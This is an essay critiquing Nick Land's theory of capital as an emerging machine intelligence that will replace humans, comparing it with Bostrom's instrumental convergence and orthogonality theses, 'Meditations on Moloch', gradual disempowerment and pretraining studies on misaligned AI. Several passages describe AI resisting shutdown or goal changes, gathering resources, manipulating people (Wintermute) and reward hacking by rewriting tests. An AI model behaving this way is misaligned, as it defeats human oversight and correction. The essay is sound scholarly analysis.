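*Neuromancer* is the most useful of the three fictions because its plot works without time travel. Wintermute is an AI owned by a rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, and a special police force exists to stop such machines from becoming too intelligent. Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer, and needs people to remove the barriers. It reaches a shattered soldier named Corto through a computer-based treatment programme and builds a new personality in him called Armitage. Armitage recruits Case, a hacker, and Molly, a hired fighter, who break into the family's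 home for their own reasons and for a long time do not know whom they are working for. Wintermute kills Armitage when he is no longer useful.

In "CyberGothic", Land reads this as a model of history. Case and Molly bring about an outcome that has been guiding them from the start, and Wintermute even uses one of Case's old memories, of burning a wasps' nest, as an image to explain itself. A software engineer who takes a job to pay the rent, and a saver whose pension fund holds shares in the company, might likewise be building something neither intends.

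People can jointly build something that none of them plans, and this is important. But Land's comparison of capital to Wintermute, the AI in *Neuromancer*, fails where his argument most depends on it. Wintermute already exists and has a plan when the novel begins, whereas the finished intelligence of capital doesn't exist yet and so cannot recruit anyone. If the plan belongs to today's markets instead, the future is no longer part of the explanation.

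### From clay to machines

The argument for human replacement, which does not depend on time running backwards, starts from a puzzle about the origin of life that "Machinic Desire" takes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Natural selection needs something that copies itself with small variations. In living things DNA does this, but DNA is so complicated that it seems to need a long period of natural selection to produce it. Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals came first. Crystals grow and break, and the pieces may inherit irregularities in the original pattern. If some patterns spread better than others, selection could begin in clay. In the process Cairns-Smith called genetic takeover, organic molecules would at first have been useful attachments to the crystals, then taken over more of the copying, and finally no longer needed the clay.

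The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the story in *Mind Children* (1988). In the passage Land quotes, Moravec describes the crystal scaffolding vanishing once organic machinery could work alone, then says that another such change is now under way in how information passes between generations. Culture and computers increasingly carry what genes once carried. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and hoped that people might copy their minds into them. Land kept the takeover and dropped the family feeling. He also named what was driving it, which he thought was capital. Put in order, his argument has six steps:

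1. A new system of copying can grow up inside an older one and depend on it.
2. If the newcomer learns to copy itself without help, it no longer needs its host.
3. Machines at present depend on people to design, build and buy them.
4. Companies replace workers with machines when machines are cheaper, and competition extends this to more and more tasks, including the making of machines.
5. Machines will therefore eventually reproduce without people.
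6. People will then be a cost without a function, and the process will discard them.

The economic step in the argument comes from "Meltdown", where Land says that capitalism treats technology as a substitute for human activity, which it records as wages. He therefore calls man "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." In "CyberGothic", he adds that technical systems stay locked in "parasitic dependence upon human social processes" as long as they cannot reproduce themselves, so the whole argument depends on their becoming able to do so.

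A machine that assembles copies of itself from parts in a warehouse is not independent, because somebody has to fill the warehouse. Suppose a robot needs a thousand kinds of component and automatic factories can make 999 of them. If people must make the last one, the robots still depend on people. To be independent, the machines would also have to run and repair the mines, power stations and chemical works. Nothing in principle rules this out, and each newly automated job brings it nearer, but automation can increase for a long time before the dependence ends.

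Cairns-Smith's hypothesis is a weak precedent because it has remained a minority view among researchers on the origin of life. Even if it is correct, it supports less than Land concludes from it. Clay still exists despite losing its supposed role in heredity, so taking over a function does not necessarily mean destroying whatever performed it before.

Horses are a better and more worrying test. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and roughly three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Owners stopped breeding animals that cost more than they earned, though nobody set out to exterminate them. Unlike horses, people vote and own property, and they can own the machines that replace them. A worker who loses a wage but holds shares in the robot factory still has an income.

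Land answers that ownership is becoming a formality. Millions of small shareholders control nothing, and he expects automatic trading to replace even the rich investor. A pensioner whose fund holds shares in three thousand companies doesn't run any of them, but she will keep receiving her pension as long as courts enforce her claim. Land would have to show that machines will not only do without human workers but also escape the courts' control, and in step 6 he just assumes this.

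In "Hypervirus", Land observes that crude viruses limit their spread by killing their hosts, while subtle ones keep the host alive. He writes in "Meltdown" that "Intelligent infections tend their hosts." On this account, capital should look after people for as long as it depends on them, but would have no reason to do so once it became independent.

### "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future"

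Land places this sentence in "Meltdown" directly after his list of accelerating dates. It could mean that people will die out, or that they will change until the word "human" no longer fits, and Land never settles which. He writes of the biosphere dissolving into the technosphere, which suggests that few people would survive. Yet near the end he tells his readers that meltdown has a place for them, as drugged fugitives with implants, which implies that they would still be alive.

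It is also unclear whether he is predicting this end or promoting it. In "Circuitries" he says that life is being phased out into something new, and that people who think they can stop it are "even more stupid than we seem". Other lines welcome the change, such as "Humanity recedes like a loathsome dream", and in "Machinic Desire" he calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization". These attitudes are hard to reconcile, because the process needs encouragement only if its course can be changed, in which case resistance might change it too.

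O'Sullivan suggests a third possibility, that the essays of the 1990s are meant to perform what they describe. He reads them as time loops, in which the predicted future acts on the present to bring itself about. This explains much of their style. "Circuitries" ends by asking how it would feel to be an agent smuggled back from the future, in a disguise so complete that it included the agent's own mind. It then asks, "Exactly like this?", which is meant to make the reader feel recruited. In "Meltdown" Land says his tactics are "not a matter of building the future, but of dismantling the past", which in practice means weakening whatever holds the process back.

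Reading the theory as a performance rather than a forecast would remove the contradiction, because a hyperstition needs people to spread it. The theory would then succeed by getting readers to act on it, perhaps by founding companies or opposing regulation, rather than by being accurate. Neither response would show that the theory was true.

Fisher, who had once been close to Land's position, reassessed it in *Post-Apocalypse Now* (2009), a talk he posted on his blog, k-punk. He still admired Land's essays and called them extraordinary, but he described their central picture, in which production is finally free of troublesome human beings, as capital's "own fantasy about itself". He also remarked that hardly anyone buys or sells anything in the fourth *Terminator* film, which is set after the machines' victory.

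One objection to the idea that capital will replace humanity is that profit requires sales, and a world without people has no human customers. Machines might trade with one another, with steelworks supplying robot factories and robot factories supplying steelworks, though it is unclear whether such a system would still be capitalism. Land seems to have seen this problem, because "CyberGothic" includes the extinction of capital among its theses. There he treats capitalism as the economic base of human security and as something the machines will also leave behind. This conflicts with "Machinic Desire", where capital is the invader, because capital can't be the coming intelligence if it is only another host that the intelligence abandons.

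Fisher returned to the subject in his last lectures, published as *Postcapitalist Desire*. Carrigan's *Nick Land's Poeticisation of Capital's Obscenity* quotes a passage in which Fisher says that Land saw capital as a planetary artificial intelligence, rather like Skynet, "retrospectively guiding all of history towards its own emergence". Fisher calls the work an "intense poeticisation of the power of capital" and connects it with the 1990s. The Soviet system had just collapsed, capitalism seemed to have no rival left, and it was easy to mistake this recent victory for the purpose of all earlier history.

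## How the theory compares with arguments about AI risk

In Land's account, as in most arguments about AI risk, people build something more capable than themselves and lose control of it. The similarity comes partly from shared reading. Land's essays cite Moravec and K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves.

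Drexler hoped assemblers would bring great benefits, but he also warned about them. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his fear that artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He therefore wanted defensive devices that would hunt down dangerous replicators. In "CyberGothic", Land quotes both this proposal and Drexler's warning that replicators and thinking machines threaten life on Earth. He places the warning in a passage about Wintermute breaking free.

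Drexler had called molecular machinery the greatest technological breakthrough in history. In "Meltdown", Land finds this misleading because he doubts that history will survive the breakthrough. Drexler's runaway replicators, known as grey goo, would only make more of themselves, whereas Land's pulp grows more intelligent as it spreads, which makes it possible to welcome the catastrophe.

Land knew the case for caution, and he gave it to characters he disliked. "Cyberrevolution" (1995) is the transcript of an imaginary television discussion about a network of saboteurs. Dr Amin, who chairs a United Nations commission on "autocatalytic nihilism", describes a breakdown of customs that nobody planned and that now feeds on itself. He asks for society's direction to be "brought back under human control" and says this may be mankind's last opportunity. The presenter thanks him, reads the weather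 and introduces a repeat of *Beavis and Butt-Head*. The essay opposes Amin's view, so quoting his plea as Land's own warning misreads it.

None of this shows that Land influenced the people who later made AI risk a field of research. They had other sources, including the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The two sides were clearly in contact by 2013, when Land was disputing the AI risk literature on his blog. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to him a year later.

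### An economy or a built agent

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It can't make any if someone switches it off, and it will make fewer if someone changes its goal. More intelligence, better technology and more raw material would all help it. A machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have the same reasons to protect itself, keep its goal, improve its abilities and gather resources.

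The problem remains even when the goal is modest. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom's other claim is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting grains of sand. He allows some exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom says that it might be hard in practice to give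 a machine the goal one wants.

| | Land in the 1990s | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What is dangerous | An economy in which markets and machines speed each other up | An artificial agent far more intelligent than people |
| Its goal | None apart from its own growth | Whatever final goal it has, however trivial |
| Why people lose control | Competitors overtake anyone who holds back | The agent has reasons to resist interference and can plan better than people |
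| Why people are in danger | They cost more than they contribute | They are possible threats and usable matter |
| Whether its victory is bad | Only by human standards, which Land rejects | Yes, unless its goal includes human welfare |

The two dangers call for different remedies. If the danger is a single agent, engineers can work on its goal before they switch it on. This wouldn't be enough if Land were right, because perfectly obedient machines could still serve companies that were driving one another to replace their staff. Conversely, a government laboratory with no customers or investors could build Bostrom's agent. Either argument could therefore be wrong without the other being wrong, and an experiment in which a chatbot deceives its supervisors isn't evidence that capital is an intelligence.

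### Whether intelligence chooses its own goal

Land attacked the orthogonality thesis in a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality". *Of Machines and Monkeys* (Malcolm Pollack, 2017) reproduces its central passage. Land accepts Omohundro's list of drives but denies that they serve any further goal, claiming that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he claims that every final value in nature began as a useful means and then grew beyond its original use. He also argues that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that works for anything else, so the drive to become more intelligent is the only goal that lasts.

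The claim about nature is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect machines to value intelligence in particular. People like sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and they now buy cola with no sugar in it. Sweetness was a means to survival and has become an end in itself. Evolution has led people to value many other things for their own sake, including music, gossip and kittens. If training shapes machines in a similar way, they might also value all kinds of things.

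A goal can also be useful to nearly everyone without being anyone's final purpose. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which helps people avoid trouble whatever else they want from life. He thinks intelligence can be useful in the same way, and that an agent may even want less of it when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

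Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for Bostrom's side with a thought experiment in which aliens offer a brilliant planner a fortune to produce paperclips. The planner could work out how to do it without caring about paperclips. An agent that did care about them could use the same plans, so its odd desire need not make it less capable. Arbital notes that this argument could fail if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they were.

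Land thinks a mind able to rethink everything would eventually rethink its goal as well. But a mind built to make paperclips would need some standard by which to judge them pointless, and the standard it already has is the number of paperclips. Bostrom argues that such an agent would usually protect its goal, since a future self that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. He lists cases in which it might change its goal, for example to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain, but none of them leads to intelligence as the final goal, which is what Land's argument requires.

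Competition favours machines that grow faster, but it doesn't favour one goal over another if both lead to the same growth. Imagine two machines that start out equal and grow by 10 per cent a year because they reinvest everything. The first values growth for its own sake, and the second plans to start making paperclips in a hundred years. They behave identically for the whole century, so competition can't eliminate one and keep the other. If the second machine instead makes enough paperclips each year to cut its growth to 9 per cent, the first will be about two and a half times its size after a hundred years. The second could have kept up, with the same goal, by waiting to make paperclips.

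A defender of Land could reply that even a patient machine has to use some resources to preserve its goal. Each time it revises its picture of the physical world, it must work out again what counts as a paperclip. This might matter in a very close race. But the amount could be tiny, and the reply works only if the race never ends. If one machine got so far ahead that it had no rivals, nothing would select against its goal.

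Land's later post "Will-to-Think" adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die. Land instead offers him a pill that would make him much more intelligent and might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that refusing it means trusting something more than intelligence, and that nobody can defend that choice without relying on thought. The argument is clever, but it treats a decision about risk as a test of loyalty to intelligence. Gandhi could value thinking very highly and still ask for a smaller dose, or wait until someone had found out what the pill did to other people's values.

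Pollack objects that Land can't know there are no purposes beyond nature. He also argues that if there are none, people are free to choose their own, and he sides with ordinary human concerns, which Land calls "monkey business". The second objection is more damaging because even if Land were right about which minds survive, no one would be obliged to side with them.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander accepted much of Land's diagnosis in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for competition that makes everyone worse off although nobody wants the result. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. Every farm earns nothing if none of them use filters and $700 if they all do. But a farmer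 who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have a reason to copy him.

Alexander feared that this kind of competition, combined with ever better technology, would eventually eliminate art, love and everything else that doesn't help anyone compete. This is close to Land's account of capital. But Alexander wrote that Land had almost reached a correct view of the future and had missed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it. If the thesis is right, there is no reason to be pleased that the most intelligent process wins.

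His own hope was for a superintelligence with human values that would be strong enough to end the competition. That is an enormous gamble, because somebody would have to give a machine the right goal and then hand it power over everyone. The fish farmers have a more ordinary solution, which is to agree on a rule and pay an inspector. Such agreements sometimes work even between countries, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They are harder to maintain when the rewards for breaking the rule are huge and an inspector can't easily see who has broken it.

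### Government by soft drink

A newer argument is closer still to Land's picture because it doesn't depend on a single machine rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Each replacement of people by AI may look sensible at the time, but as AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, can ignore its citizens much as some oil-rich states do.

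Land had sketched a comic version in "Meat" (1995). Coke and Pepsi have replaced the Republican and Democratic parties, AI-based stock markets run both companies, and a facsimile of Michael Jackson is in the White House. Each corporation governs under its rival's scrutiny and judges its performance by soft-drink sales. The state's share of the economy is below 5 per cent, corruption has fallen sharply, and income per head has grown by 17 per cent a year for five years, more than doubling. But welfare and public medicine have disappeared, violence is out of control, and Philip Morris sells crack.

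Land's joke about government by soft drink has a serious point, that a system can score well on growth and efficiency while the society it governs falls apart. But his imaginary government still depends on people because it has to sell them drinks. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this dependence might weaken. People who lose their wages can buy less, and under Land's imaginary government they would also lose their vote.

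Land later supported something similar in earnest. *Nick Land*, a magazine profile by Pax Americana, describes his support for the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that states should be run like companies, with a chief executive and shareholders. Residents could not vote, but they could leave, and the fear of losing them would keep the government efficient. This incentive works only while the government needs residents. If machines did the work and generated the tax revenue, a country could lose half its population and become more profitable.

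Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that gradual disempowerment seems unlikely if engineers can cheaply make each AI system faithful to the person it serves. A citizen with a faithful and very capable adviser could ask which law or investment would leave them powerless in ten years, and act on the answer. That would help a great deal, though it would help people with property and votes more than people who had lost them. The adviser might also understand the trap but have no way out to offer, just as any of the fish farmers could explain why the lake was dying but couldn't stop it alone.

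### Stories about machines that turn on people

Language models allow a literal test of the CCRU's idea of hyperstition, because they learn from text and much of the text about AI describes it as dangerous. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on collections of text that differed in what they said about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training for helpfulness weakened these differences but did not remove them.

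Nathan Hu and colleagues had reported a related result in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test that checks a program. The researchers wrote one set of documents saying that Anthropic's model Claude often did this and another saying that it never did. Neither set demonstrated how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more likely to cheat, although standard further training removed the most serious behaviour.

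These experiments are better evidence for hyperstition than the invention of cyberspace is, since the researchers could change the stories and keep everything else the same. The cause also comes before the effect, in the ordinary way. People write a story, a company trains a model on it, and the model behaves a little more like the machine in the story. Tice and colleagues found that stories about good behaviour had the larger effect, so if fictions about AI do make themselves real, people can write different ones.

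### The laboratory

AI came from laboratories, contrary to one of Land's forecasts. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then deliberately trained larger and larger models. In "Machinic Desire", Land had denied that AI would arrive by "visiting us in some software engineering laboratory", and expected it to exceed any planned research project. In "Meltdown", he said it was already arriving by itself, through artificial life.

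Land was more accurate about who would fund AI and which kind would succeed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors were giving. "Meltdown" contrasts expert systems, whose rules programmers write by hand, with connectionist AI, which uses networks that learn from examples. Land expected the networks to be explosive and hard to predict. They have since overtaken expert systems, and the engineers who train them often can't predict what a new model will be able to do.

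Land has also been consistent about speed. Pax Americana quotes a 2017 essay in which he writes that "thinking takes time" and that people may be running out of time to think the process through. Many people who worry about AI risk would agree, and some want governments to slow AI companies down for that reason.
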